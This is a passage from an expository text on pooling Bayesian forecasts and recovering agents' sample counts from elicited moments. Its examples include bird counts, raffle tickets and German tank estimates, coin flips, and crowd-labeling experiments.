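The principal can sometimes pool forecasts without recovering the sample counts. For example, if everyone already knew λ exactly, every pair of hyperparameters would give the same forecast, and further data would not change it. The condition in Theorem 2 would hold, but the principal could not tell from the forecasts how long anyone had watched. To recover the minutes, the principal needs forecasts that determine n.

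Frongillo and colleagues conjecture that in an exponential family the map from hyperparameters to forecasts is one-to-one exactly when φ(x) has fewer components than the number of possible outcomes minus one. A bird count meets this condition because it has infinitely many possible values and its statistic has one component.

They start from the fact that ν/n is the expected value of φ(x), so two pairs with different ratios must give different forecasts. If the ratio is fixed, increasing n concentrates the belief about θ around a single value, and the forecast approaches that of someone certain of that value. If the forecast always gets closer as n grows, no two values of n can give the same forecast. They did not prove in general that it always gets closer, but this is easy to check for birds because the variance is μ1 + μ1/n, which falls as n rises.

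For Poisson counts, a complete forecast contains even more information, because two different distributions over λ never lead to the same forecast. Feller published this result in 1943, and *A Criterion for Extending Continuous-Mixture Identifiability Results* (Powers and Xu, 2025) builds on it. A principal with an agent's complete forecast could therefore, in theory, recover the agent's whole posterior, even if the prior were not gamma.

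In practice this kind of recovery can be very difficult. *Sharp minimax rates and adaptive estimation of latent proportions* (2026) concerns a related problem with pairs of counts, in which the distribution of the counts exactly determines the distribution of the underlying rates. Even so, without further assumptions about the rates, the error of the best possible estimate of the quantity studied in the paper falls only logarithmically as the data grow. Assuming a gamma prior makes eBird's problem much easier because only two numbers must be found for each person, but even these are sensitive to small errors.

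### How small errors change the answer

A's second moment of 11.2 is the sum of the squared mean (7.84), the mean (2.8) and a remainder of 0.56. Only the remainder, 5% of the total, depends on how long A watched. If A reports 11.5 instead of 11.2, the remainder becomes 0.86 and n falls from 5 to about 3.3. The table shows the effect of other errors when A's mean and both of B's reports are correct.

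| A's reported second moment | n for A | Minutes credited to A | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.21 |
| 11.2 (correct) | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.29 |
| 10.9 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 2.44 |
| 10.7 | 46.7 | 45.7 | 2.67 |
| 10.6 | −70.0 | −71.0 | 2.92 |

Reporting 11.5 cuts A's credited time by 44% but lowers the pooled forecast by only 3%. In the last row, the recovered time is impossible, yet the forecast of 2.92 looks reasonable even though it is higher than both A's and B's. A principal should therefore check the recovered sample counts before using the forecast.

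An error in the mean can affect n more than an error of the same size in the second moment. If A reports a mean of 2.9 instead of 2.8 but gives the correct second moment, the denominator becomes −0.11 and n is again negative.

The difficulty grows with the time people spend watching, because the informative part of the second moment is μ1/n. Compare A with someone who has seen 138 birds in 49 minutes. This person's hyperparameters are (140, 50), so they also expect 2.8 birds per minute. Their forecasts for the next minute are:

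| Birds in the next minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast after 4 minutes (A) | 0.078 | 0.182 | 0.227 | 0.202 | 0.143 | 0.168 |
| Forecast after 49 minutes | 0.063 | 0.172 | 0.237 | 0.220 | 0.154 | 0.154 |

Every entry differs by less than two percentage points, and the second moments are 11.2 and about 10.7. If everyone who expects 2.8 birds per minute overstates the second moment by 0.3, the formula can never return an n above 2.8/0.3, or about 9.3, even for someone who has watched for years.

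Agents have little financial reason to be this precise. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 11.5 costs A an average of 0.3² = 0.09, out of an expected payment of 133.28. The actual payment depends heavily on luck, since A would receive 247.52 if the representative saw four birds and would owe 133.28 if she saw none. Making all the payments larger would raise the cost of an error, but would raise the risk in the same proportion.

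Two changes to the protocol would help. First, agents could report the mean and the variance, and eBird could convert the variance to a second moment before paying them. Honest reports would still earn the highest expected payment. If A reported the correct variance of 3.36 but overstated the mean as 2.9, the formula would give n = 2.9/(3.36 − 2.9), or about 6.3, instead of a negative number.

Second, the representative could count for longer. Over ten minutes, Poisson noise contributes ten times as much variance as over one minute, but uncertainty about λ contributes a hundred times as much. A's forecast for a ten-minute count has a mean of 28 and a variance of 84, of which 56 comes from not knowing λ. Overstating the variance by 10% would lower the recovered n from 5 to about 4.3, compared with about 3.1 for a one-minute count.

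### When the birds don't follow the model

Frongillo and colleagues prefer moments to complete forecasts because moments stay meaningful if the model is wrong.

For example, suppose the birds always arrive in pairs, and the number of pairs per minute follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1.4. The mean count is still 2.8 birds, but the variance is 5.6, twice that of a Poisson distribution with the same mean. Agent C has watched long enough to know this. C's forecast gives odd counts a probability of zero, which no negative binomial distribution does, so eBird would find no hyperparameters that match the complete forecast.

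If eBird asks for moments instead, C reports 2.8 and 13.44. Both numbers accurately describe C's beliefs, and eBird can still use them approximately, for instance by averaging C's mean with other people's. But the formula for the watching time no longer works. It gives n = 2.8/(13.44 − 7.84 − 2.8) = 1, the same as the prior, so eBird would conclude that its most experienced observer had not watched at all. It would also find that ν had risen by 0.8, meaning that C had seen 0.8 birds in no time. Since that is impossible, eBird would at least know that something was wrong.

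Real counts often need other models too. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology's *Modeling Relative Abundance*, a guide to analyzing eBird data, warns that the distribution of counts can vary strongly between species, seasons and regions. It compares three alternatives to the plain Poisson distribution, including the negative binomial and a version of the Poisson with extra zeros.

*Comparing N-mixture models and GLMMs for relative abundance estimation* fits six models to each of 396 sets of eBird counts from California and compares them using a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. A Poisson regression did best on 88 sets (22%) and a negative binomial regression on 61 (15%). On the other 247, the best model was one that separates the number of birds present from the chance of detecting them. Where counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, as with the pairs, experienced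 observers who know this will make forecasts that imply less observation time than they actually spent.

Birdwatchers at the same spot may be sampling different rates. According to eBird's guide to its data, the chance of detecting a bird depends on the time of day, the weather and the number of observers, among other things. Some records also overlap, because people who go birding together can share a checklist. In the October 2023 data for the US state of Georgia, merging shared checklists reduced the number of checklists from 1,249,905 to 1,120,132. Without this merging, adding the hyperparameter updates would count the same birds and minutes more than once.

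## Raffle tickets: a summary that takes a maximum instead of a sum

Some conjugate priors allow pooling even though one of their hyperparameters doesn't update by addition. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to know how many raffle tickets a fair has sold, and asks random people for their ticket numbers. The estimate depends only on the highest number in the sample and how many tickets the sample contains.

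### The highest ticket and the count

Let θ be the number of tickets sold. If we treat ticket numbers as continuous, the number x on a random ticket has a uniform distribution:

p(x | θ) = 1/θ for 0 ≤ x ≤ θ, and 0 otherwise.

The conjugate prior is the Pareto distribution, which has a lowest possible value, ν, and a tail that falls as a power of θ:

p(θ | ν, n) = n ν^n / θ^(n+1) for θ ≥ ν, and 0 otherwise.

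Its mean is nν/(n − 1) when n is above 1, and the probability that θ exceeds some larger number t is (ν/t)^n.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by 1/θ, which raises the exponent from n + 1 to n + 2. It also rules out every θ below x, because nobody can hold ticket 340 if the fair sold only 300. The values that remain are at least as large as both ν and x, so

(ν, n) becomes (max(ν, x), n + 1).

Each ticket still adds one to n, but ν is now a running maximum.

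No statistic φ(x) can turn this into a linear update. Ticket 290 raises ν from 100 to 290 but leaves ν unchanged if it is already 340, so φ(290) would have to be positive in the first case and zero in the second. No relabeling of ν, such as taking its logarithm, removes this contradiction.

Other updates don't look like addition but become addition when the hyperparameters are rewritten. *A Channel-Based Perspective on Conjugate Priors* (Jacobs, 2017) allows an update to be any function of the old hyperparameters and an observation. One of its examples updates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution by a complicated formula, which becomes addition if we track μ/σ² and 1/σ² instead.

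In an exponential family, the factor exp(θ·φ(x) − g(θ)) is never zero, so whether an observation is possible can't depend on θ. But ticket 340 can be drawn only if θ is at least 340. The uniform model is therefore not an exponential family, and the theorem on fixed-size summaries doesn't apply to it.

Other models of this kind also have conjugate priors. *Analytical Conjugate Priors for Subclasses of Generalized Pareto Distributions* (2023) derives priors for four families in which the lowest possible observation is unknown, including a uniform distribution with both ends unknown. In a raffle whose first ticket could have any number, each person would report their lowest and highest numbers and their count.

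### Pooling two people's tickets

Suppose the common prior is (100, 3). Agent A holds 2 tickets, the higher numbered 340, and agent B holds 4, the highest numbered 290.

| | Tickets | Highest | (ν, n) | Mean of θ | Chance that θ is above 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common prior | 0 | none | (100, 3) | 150.0 | 0.008 |
| Agent A | 2 | 340 | (340, 5) | 425.0 | 0.145 |
| Agent B | 4 | 290 | (290, 7) | 338.3 | 0.022 |
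| Pooled | 6 | 340 | (340, 9) | 382.5 | 0.031 |

The pooled ν is the largest reported ν, and the pooled n is 3 + 2 + 4 = 9. The posterior mean is 9 × 340/8 = 382.5.

Averaging A's and B's means gives 381.7, which is close to the correct pooled mean of 382.5 only by luck. If B's highest ticket had been number 200, B's mean would have been 233.3 and the average 329.2, which is impossible because A holds ticket 340. The pooled mean would still be 382.5. B's four tickets lower it from A's 425 because none of them exceeds 340, and how far below 340 they are makes no difference.

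A's and B's posteriors both include the prior. Counting it twice doesn't change the maximum, since the largest of 340, 290 and 100 is 340 however many times 100 appears, so only n needs a subtraction. Adding the two values of n without subtracting the prior's gives 12 instead of 9, which lowers the mean to 370.9 and the chance of more than 500 tickets from 3% to 1%.

The same is true of repeated data. If a friend of A's also reports ticket 340, the maximum stays correct but the count is one too high.

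The drawback is that nobody can undo a maximum. When hyperparameters add, a principal who knows the agents' priors can subtract each agent's own, even if the priors differ. Suppose B was sure that the fair sold at least 400 tickets and started from (400, 3). B's posterior would be (400, 7). The principal could still work out that B held four tickets, but she would know only that none of them was numbered above 400. Given A's 340, the correct combined ν could be anything from 340 to 400.

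### Recovering the count from a forecast

The principal can use one more random ticket as her check observation and pay each agent for forecasts of its number and of the square of its number, as in the bird example. For a given θ, the expected number is θ/2 and the expected square is θ²/3. Averaging these over the Pareto distribution gives

μ1 = nν / (2(n − 1)) and μ2 = nν² / (3(n − 2)).

Dividing μ2 by μ1² removes ν:

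R = μ2/μ1² = 4(n − 1)² / (3n(n − 2)).

Since n(n − 2) equals (n − 1)² − 1, this is an equation for (n − 1)² alone. It has one positive solution for n:

n = 1 + √(3R/(3R − 4)), and then ν = 2μ1(n − 1)/n.

The formula works only for n above 2, because the second moment is otherwise infinite. Frongillo and colleagues call this a requirement of the prior, but a Pareto distribution is proper for any positive n.

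For A, μ1 is 212.5 and μ2 is about 64,222, so R is 64/45, or about 1.422. Then 3R/(3R − 4) is 16, which gives n = 1 + 4 = 5 and ν = 340. Subtracting the prior's 3 from n gives 2, the number of A's tickets.

This calculation is even more sensitive to errors than the one for birds. R is always above 4/3, but only by 4/(3n(n − 2)), which shrinks roughly as 1/n². B's R is about 1.371. If B understates the second moment by 2%, the formula gives n = 12.2, or about nine tickets for B instead of four. At 3%, there is no solution.

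A complete forecast gives n more directly. Its density is flat up to ν and then falls as a power of x. The probability that the next ticket is above ν is 1/(n + 1), which is one in six for A. Different pairs (ν, n) always give different forecasts, so the raffle, like the bird counts, meets the simple test for pooling from forecasts alone.

The highest number seen is a poor estimate of θ because there may be a higher ticket. Minka (2001), in *Bayesian inference of a uniform distribution*, points out that it is the maximum-likelihood estimate but is unsuitable for predicting new data. Using that estimate would rule out any ticket above 340, while the pooled forecast gives such a ticket a probability of one in ten.

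### Which summaries can be merged

Computer scientists have a general name for what sums and maximums have in common. Agarwal, Cormode and colleagues, in *Mergeable Summaries*, call a method of summarizing data mergeable if two summaries are enough to produce a summary of both data sets together, without any loss of accuracy or increase in the permitted size. For the raffle, the summary is the highest ticket m and the count k:

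(m1, k1) merged with (m2, k2) gives (max(m1, m2), k1 + k2).

The order and grouping of the merges don't affect the result. Each stall at the fair could combine its customers' reports into a single pair, and the organizer could then combine the stalls' pairs and include the prior's (100, 3) once at the end. Agarwal and colleagues consider similar arrangements, such as a network in which each sensor merges the summaries it receives with its own and passes the result on. With some earlier methods the error grew at each merge, so the designer had to know in advance how many rounds of merging there would be.

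They also note that mergeability is a stronger requirement than being able to update a summary one item at a time. *Moment-Based Quantile Sketches for Efficient High Cardinality Aggregation Queries* (2018) points out that histograms whose bars each hold the same number of items can't be merged accurately, because when two bars overlap, nobody can tell how the items inside them are arranged.

Medians have the same problem. Suppose one person holds tickets 4, 5 and 6 and another holds 9, 10 and 11. Their medians are 5 and 10, and the median of all six tickets is 7.5. If the first person's 6 were a 12, both people would report the same medians as before, but the overall median would be 9.5.

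### Whole numbers without repeats

Real ticket numbers are whole, and no two people hold the same ticket. Simon (2023), in *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem*, gives the exact calculation for N tanks numbered from 1 to N. If someone captures k of them at random, every possible sequence of k different numbers has probability

1 / (N(N − 1)…(N − k + 1)),

provided that N is at least as large as the highest number, m. The posterior therefore still depends on the data only through m and k. In the raffle example, using this formula with a whole-number version of the same prior lowers the pooled mean of 382.5 by less than one ticket.

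The difference matters more when the sample is a large share of the total. It also means the agents' data are no longer independent given N, because B can't hold a ticket that A holds. Merging the summaries still gives the exact answer, but multiplying the agents' posteriors doesn't.

In Simon's example there are 20 tanks, and the prior makes every total up to 35 equally likely. Three captured tanks, the highest numbered 15, give an 80% range of 15 to 25 for the total. Nine more captures raise the highest number to 19 and narrow the range to 19 or 20. If two army units had made these captures separately, merging (15, 3) with (19, 9) would give (19, 12) and a probability of 0.58 that there are exactly 19 tanks. Multiplying the units' posteriors would give 0.51, because that calculation allows both units to capture the same tank.

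### Estimating German tank production

The standard estimate for this problem, which Simon credits to Goodman, is m + m/k − 1. It adds the average gap between the observed numbers to the highest one. For the six raffle tickets it gives 395.7, higher than the posterior mean of 382.5 because it does not use the prior.

The problem takes its name from work during the Second World War. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, describe how analysts at the American embassy in London began in early 1943 to study the markings on captured German equipment. Manufacturers had numbered their products to trace faults and manage spare parts. After the war, the analysts could compare their estimates of monthly tank production with German records:

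| | Actual output | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate from conventional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The conventional estimates were four to eight times too high. The serial-number estimates were much closer, though the one for June 1940 was still 39% too high.

The closest match to the raffle was an estimate for the Panther tank shortly before D-Day. The Allies had two captured Panthers to examine. Each had 48 rubber-tired wheels, and each tire carried the number of the mold it was made in. About 20 of the tires came from one manufacturer, and their highest mold number was 77. The analysts estimated that this manufacturer had about 80 molds. Goodman's formula gives 79.9.

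Ruggles and Brodie put the probability at 13 in 14 that this estimate was less than 10% too low. A Pareto distribution with ν = 77 and n = 20 gives almost the same answer, a probability of 0.93 that there were fewer than 88 molds. The analysts used the number of molds at each company and British manufacturers' experience of how much a mold could produce to estimate that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month in February 1944; the actual number was 276.

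For most of the work, the highest number and the count would not have been enough. The numbers on tank chassis had gaps, because each new model started a new block of 100 even if the previous block was unfinished. The analysts noticed this because they had kept the individual numbers. Of the Mark I chassis numbers they had collected, 37% were in the first quarter of a block and only 18% in the last. They used these proportions to estimate how many numbers Germany had skipped. Gearbox numbers ran in one or two unbroken series for each type of tank, so a few examples were enough.

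The method did worst where the sample missed part of what Germany had produced. The first report on V-2 rockets estimated at least 670, when there had been 1,900. Many of the rockets it missed were experimental ones, which were numbered in a separate series and never reached England or Belgium. Estimates of assault guns were 71% too low for 1942 and 62% too low for 1943, largely because the people collecting markings had concentrated on tanks and recorded none from many types of assault gun.

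## Coin flips and categories: when a forecast hides the number of observations

Forecasters reveal how much they have observed when they predict a bird count or a ticket number, but not when they predict a coin flip. In an example from Frongillo and colleagues, Bob and Carol have each seen some flips of the same coin. Bob reports that the coin is fair, and Carol reports that heads is ten times as likely as tails. Even if the principal knows that Carol saw 20 flips, she can't tell whether Bob saw none and is repeating the prior, or saw 1,000 and is almost certain that the coin is fair.

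The difference can matter a lot. Suppose the common prior is Beta(1, 1) and Carol has seen 8 heads in 8 flips. Her posterior is Beta(9, 1), so she forecasts 0.9, while Bob forecasts 0.5.

| What Bob saw | Bob's beta distribution | Bob's forecast | Pooled beta distribution | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1) | 0.5 | (9, 1) | 0.900 |
| 5 heads in 10 flips | (6, 6) | 0.5 | (14, 6) | 0.700 |
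| 500 heads in 1,000 flips | (501, 501) | 0.5 | (509, 501) | 0.504 |

The principal hears the same two forecasts in every row, so any answer she computes from them can be right in only one row. Their average, 0.7, is right only if Bob saw ten flips. Carol's forecast is ambiguous too, because 17 heads in 18 flips would also give 0.9. If Carol had seen those 18 flips and Bob had seen 5 heads in 10, the pooled forecast would be 0.767.

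The forecast is ν/n, so multiplying both hyperparameters by the same number leaves it unchanged. For birds, the principal solved this problem by asking for the second moment. That doesn't work for a coin, because x is either 0 or 1, so x² equals x and the second moment equals the forecast.

### More than two categories

The same problem arises with K categories, such as the faces of a die. The standard prior is the Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

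θ_1^(α_1−1) × θ_2^(α_2−1) × … × θ_K^(α_K−1),

where θ_i is the true chance of category i. With two categories this is the beta distribution. Observing category i adds one to α_i, so each α_i is a running count that includes the prior's imaginary observations. Statisticians often call these numbers pseudo-counts. Their total is n, and the forecast for category i is α_i/n.

Suppose the prior is (1, 1, 1) and an agent forecasts 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for three categories. A second agent has seen the third category five times and nothing else.

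| First agent's observations | Pseudo-counts | Pooled pseudo-counts | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | (2, 2, 1) | (2, 2, 6) | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 |
| 7, 7, 3 | (8, 8, 4) | (8, 8, 9) | 0.32, 0.32, 0.36 |
| 79, 79, 39 | (80, 80, 40) | (80, 80, 45) | 0.39, 0.39, 0.22 |

A forecast over K categories contains only K − 1 independent numbers, because the probabilities add up to one, but there are K pseudo-counts to recover.

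The exception is a prior such as Beta(1, √2), under which every combination of head and tail counts gives a different forecast. A forecast with unlimited decimal places would then reveal the counts. This is useless in practice because very different counts can give nearly equal forecasts. Someone who has seen no flips and someone who has seen 29 heads in 70 flips give forecasts that differ by less than 0.0001.

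### Asking whether two observations will match

The principal can recover the counts if she has two check observations instead of one. Frongillo and colleagues have her ask each agent for the forecast p of the first observation, and for the probability b that the two observations will be the same. She then pays

log p(x1) + 2bm − b²,

where m is 1 if the observations match and 0 if they don't. The first term is the logarithmic rule, and the rest is the quadratic rule applied to m, so honest reports of p and b earn the highest expected payment. The published version adds that the choice of scoring rules doesn't matter, as long as they are proper.

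The second report is informative because an agent who is unsure of the coin's bias would learn from the first flip. If it lands heads, the agent would consider another head more likely. An agent who already knows the bias would learn nothing, and so expects fewer matches.

The linear update gives the exact value of b. The first observation is category i with probability p_i. If that happens, α_i and n each rise by one, and the probability that the second observation is also i becomes

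(α_i + 1)/(n + 1) = (n p_i + 1)/(n + 1).

Multiplying this by p_i and adding over all the categories gives the probability of a match:

b = (n‖p‖² + 1)/(n + 1) = ‖p‖² + (1 − ‖p‖²)/(n + 1).

Here ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities, p_1² + … + p_K². Solving for n gives

n = (1 − b)/(b − ‖p‖²),

and then α_i = n p_i. Frongillo and colleagues reach the same result by adding up the variances of the θ_i. Both versions of their paper misprint the final expression for b with a minus sign between its two terms, but their formula for n is correct.

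For Carol, ‖p‖² is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so b = 0.82 + 0.18/11, or about 0.836. From her two reports, the principal computes n = 0.1636/0.01636 = 10 and ν = 9. Subtracting the prior leaves 8 heads in 8 flips. Bob's reports now distinguish the three cases:

| | Forecast of heads | Probability of a match, b | Recovered n | Flips seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | 0.9 | 0.836 | 10 | 8 |
| Bob, no flips | 0.5 | 0.667 | 2 | 0 |
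| Bob, 10 flips | 0.5 | 0.538 | 12 | 10 |
| Bob, 1,000 flips | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 1,002 | 1,000 |

A second observation can make other quantities easier to elicit. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) considers ‖p‖², the chance that two independent draws from a known distribution p will match. Eliciting it with one observation takes as many reported numbers as eliciting the whole distribution, but with two observations a single number is enough. In *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, Frongillo and Waggoner mention another quantity that two observations make easy to elicit, the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality using the average difference between two draws.

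Bob's b is higher than ‖p‖² because he doesn't know the coin's bias, and the principal learns n from the gap between the two.

The fewer flips Bob has seen, the more a new flip changes his forecast. When the first check flip lands heads, his forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.667 if he had seen no flips, to 0.538 if he had seen 10, and to 0.5005 if he had seen 1,000. *Convex order and preservation of convexity for Bayesian posterior updates* (Bayraktar and Wang, 2026) proves a version of this for one-parameter exponential families, without requiring a conjugate prior. If two observers have the same forecast now and will see the same amount of new data, the one with fewer past observations has a future forecast that is more spread out around the current one.

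### How precise the answers must be

When p is one half, b exceeds 0.5 by 0.5/(n + 1). If Bob rounds b to a whole percentage, he reports 50% for any n above 99. The formula then divides by zero, and the principal can't tell 100 flips from a million.

Small errors in p can be worse. Suppose Carol reports b correctly but forecasts 0.91 instead of 0.90. Then ‖p‖² rises from 0.82 to 0.8362, almost as high as b, and the recovered n jumps from 10 to 1,000. If Bob had seen 5 heads in 10 flips, the pooled forecast would be 0.906 instead of 0.7. If Carol forecast 0.89, the recovered n would be about 5.

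As with the birds, the payments give agents little reason to be so careful. Reporting 0.91 costs Carol about 0.0006 in expected payment under the logarithmic rule. If Bob has seen 10 flips and reports a b of 0.5 instead of 0.538, he loses about 0.0015, on a scale where payments for b can range from −1 to 1. Both losses are so small that an agent may never notice the mistake.

Like a longer bird count, more check flips would make the differences easier to report. If the principal plans to flip the coin M times, the variance of an agent's forecast for the number of heads is

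M p(1 − p)(n + M)/(n + 1),

where p is now the forecast of heads. For 100 flips, Bob's standard deviation is about 29 heads if he has seen nothing, 15 if he has seen 10 flips and 5.2 if he has seen 1,000. People may find it easier to say whether they expect the total to fall within 5 or 15 of 50 than to distinguish a b of 0.5005 from one of 0.538. Even so, nobody could expect an agent to separate 1,000 flips from 10,000, since the standard deviation for a coin known to be fair is 5. And a principal who can get 100 flips of her own has less need of Bob and Carol.

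The principal can also ask experts to predict each other's answers instead of a second check observation, as Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025) propose in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*. They show that when the unknown quantity is a sum of independent signals, one suitably chosen question per expert is enough to pool all the experts' information, even if some experts see the same signals. They say the earlier method of eliciting confidence needs narrow assumptions about the experts' information.

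### Two conjectures about exponential families

Frongillo and colleagues ended their paper with two conjectures. The first is that one check observation is enough for pooling in an exponential family if and only if

number of possible outcomes > dim φ + 1,

where dim φ is the number of components of φ(x), none of them redundant. This is the same condition under which they expect forecasts to determine the hyperparameters. Bird counts meet it, but coins fail it, with two outcomes and one component, and so do K categories, which need K − 1 components.

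The conjecture is false as stated. One counterexample is a die with an unknown chance of landing on six, whose other five faces are equally likely. The statistic is 1 for a six and 0 for anything else, so it has one component, and there are six outcomes. The conjecture therefore implies that one check roll is enough. But the die is equivalent to a coin with tails split into five equal parts. The forecast is ν/n for a six and a fifth of the remainder for each other face, so it doesn't determine n.

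Counting the different values of φ(x) instead of the outcomes would exclude the die, but it wouldn't save the conjecture. Suppose each observation is a flip of two separate coins, with unknown and unrelated biases. There are four outcomes, and φ(x) has two components, one for each coin, so it takes four different values. In this family,

g(θ) = log(1 + e^θ1) + log(1 + e^θ2),

so the standard prior splits into two independent beta distributions that share the same n. The forecast of two heads is (ν1/n)(ν2/n), and the other three outcomes also depend only on these ratios.

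Say Carol has seen both coins land heads in all 8 of her observations, and Bob gives each coin a probability of one half of landing heads. Bob's forecast for two heads is 0.25 however many flips he has seen, but the correct pooled forecast is 0.81 if he has seen none and 0.49 if he has seen each coin land heads 5 times in 10.

With the corrected way of counting, one direction of the conjecture holds for regular families with one component. The proof uses an argument from Yu's *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011). In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines, and learns only about the one they choose. Yu showed that if an option's expected payoff stays the same, the option becomes more attractive as its prior sample size falls, because there is more left to learn about it.

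Part of the proof compares two priors that have the same ν/n but different values of n. The logarithm of the ratio of their densities is a constant plus a multiple of

θν/n − g(θ),

which is concave in θ. The two densities can therefore cross at most twice. Computing a forecast averages over θ, and this averaging can't create extra crossings. Yu used this to show that the forecast with the smaller n is more spread out. The same rule implies that the two forecasts can agree on at most two values of φ(x). If φ(x) has three or more possible values, the forecasts must differ, so the principal can recover n.

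The second conjecture is that two check observations are always enough. The principal would ask for the expected values of φ(x1) and the product φ(x1)φ(x2). If φ has several components, the principal would ask for the expected values of all products of a component of φ(x1) and a component of φ(x2), instead of the single product. For a coin, the product is 1 only if both flips land heads.

Subtracting (ν/n)² from the expected product gives the covariance of the two observations, which equals the variance of the agent's belief about the true mean of φ(x). Frongillo and colleagues expected this variance to fall as n rises. For one component, the crossing argument shows that it does when ν/n is held fixed and the variance is finite, so the second conjecture is true in this case.

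For several components, one extra question gets around the difficulty. Because the posterior mean is a weighted average, a change of one unit in φ(x1) changes the expected φ(x2) by 1/(n + 1), which means that

covariance of φ(x1) and φ(x2) = (variance of φ(x1))/(n + 1).

If the principal also asks for the expected square of φ(x1), she can solve for n. With several components, she can do this for any one of them. In the two-coin example, she can find n from the first coin alone.

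Actuaries knew the same relation long before. In *Credible Means Are Exact Bayesian for Exponential Families*, Jewell found that, for insurance customers whose risks differ, the total variance of a claim is n_0 + 1 times the variance of the customers' true means. The formula requires finite variances and a prior density that falls to zero at the boundary of its range. Jewell argued that the density usually does so, but later added a note at proof stage about a counterexample found by Miller and Banerjee.

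The second conjecture still seems open when φ(x) has several components and the principal doesn't ask the extra question. Whether it holds matters less for pooling, since a principal who has two check observations can ask the extra question without more data.

### Pooling labels from a crowd

Coins are difficult because the chance of heads could be any number from 0 to 1. The problem is different when the truth has only a few possible values and everyone knows how reliable each observation is. *Eliciting Categorical Data for Optimal Aggregation* (Ho, Frongillo and Chen, 2016) studies questions with k possible answers, such as whether a picture shows carpet or granite. Each agent sees an unknown number of noisy samples. A sample matches the correct answer with probability 1 − ε + ε/k and each wrong answer with probability ε/k. Everyone knows ε and the prior probability of each answer.

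Suppose a coin is equally likely to have an 80% or a 20% chance of landing heads. This is the model with k = 2 and ε = 0.4. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four, so a head and a tail cancel out. If Bob forecasts 0.5, he has seen equal numbers of heads and tails. The pooled forecast is then the same as Carol's, whether Bob saw no flips or 1,000.

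Ho and colleagues prove that this works for any number of answers. An agent's forecast determines how many more samples they saw for one answer than for another. The principal adds these differences across agents and converts the totals into the pooled forecast, without learning how many samples anyone saw. The case meets the condition of Theorem 2 even though different records can give the same forecast.

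Ho and colleagues present this as resolving the earlier impossibility result for categories, but it depends on the new assumptions and doesn't help with a coin whose bias could be anything. If agents disagreed about ε, they would convert the same samples into different forecasts, and the principal would recover the wrong differences.

Ho and colleagues point out that agents may be unable to distinguish 92% from 93%, and that principals often have to use multiple-choice questions, where each choice stands for a range of beliefs. Not every set of ranges allows a payment that rewards honesty, but with two answers and two choices, any single threshold between the ranges allows one.

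For one agent, the best threshold is 50%, which amounts to asking which answer is more likely. For many agents, numerical calculations put the best threshold at the prior probability. Suppose 80% of the pictures show carpet, and a worker's evidence favors granite by three to one. The prior odds of four to one for carpet become four to three, so the worker still gives carpet a probability of 57%. If the principal asks which it is, the worker will choose carpet. If the principal instead asks whether the probability of carpet is above 80%, the worker will answer no, and the principal learns which way the evidence pointed. With the first question, a thousand workers with similar evidence would all choose carpet, and a majority vote would in effect count the prior a thousand times.

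Ho and colleagues propose a simple approximation for pooling the answers. They assume that every worker saw the same number of samples and replace each choice with the average sample counts that would lead to it. They then add up the counts and choose the most probable answer, using the prior only once.

They first tried this on existing data from Shah and Zhou, whose workers had chosen an answer and one of two confidence levels. They assumed four samples per worker and ε = 0.85, and the method made fewer errors than majority voting on every data set and for every number of workers. On a task about national flags, the improvement was relatively small but statistically significant in every setting they plotted.

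Next, they ran an experiment with 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker labeled 20 blurred pictures, after learning that 80% of them showed carpet and 20% granite. They paid each worker 10 cents, plus a bonus based on five randomly chosen pictures.

| | Standard question | Threshold question |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 105 | 95 |
| Choices | Carpet or granite | Probability of carpet above 80%, or not |
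| Bonus for a correct carpet picture | 4 cents | 2 cents |
| Bonus for a correct granite picture | 4 cents | 8 cents |

The unequal bonuses make a worker indifferent between the two choices when they think the probability of carpet is 80%. A worker who thinks the probability is q expects 2q cents from the first choice and 8(1 − q) cents from the second, and these are equal when q is 0.8.

Workers who got the threshold question were more likely to make the choice corresponding to granite on every picture, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). Combining their answers with the new method, assuming one sample per worker, gave considerably fewer errors than a majority vote on the standard question. The researchers also tried each pooling method on the other group's answers, and both combinations did worse. The experiment tested only one task with one prior. The two groups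 differed in their bonuses as well as in the wording of the question, so the experiment can't separate the effects of bonus and wording. Workers also didn't give full forecasts, so the results are no evidence that people can report probabilities precisely enough for a principal to recover their sample counts.

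## Noisy measurements: bets and market prices

A forecast for a measurement has a center and a spread, unlike a forecast for a coin flip, which is a single number. The spread narrows as the forecaster collects data. Three economists designed a betting platform for such forecasts in 2007, and Frongillo and colleagues treat its model as a special case of theirs. Prediction markets also combine the beliefs of people who bet on a quantity, but each person's weight in the price usually depends on something other than how much data they hold.

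### Precision as a count

Suppose several people take the temperature of a cold store. The true temperature is θ, and each reading x has a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1. The common prior for θ is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. In this family φ(x) is x and g(θ) is θ²/2, so after N readings the density of θ is proportional to

exp(νθ − nθ²/2), where ν = Σ x and n = 1 + N.

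This is a normal distribution with mean ν/n and variance 1/n. The precision of the belief about θ, meaning the inverse of its variance, is therefore n, which is also the number of readings, including the prior's one imaginary reading.

Agent A has three readings that sum to 6, and agent B has eight that sum to 8.

| | Readings | (ν, n) | Mean | Variance of θ | Variance of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
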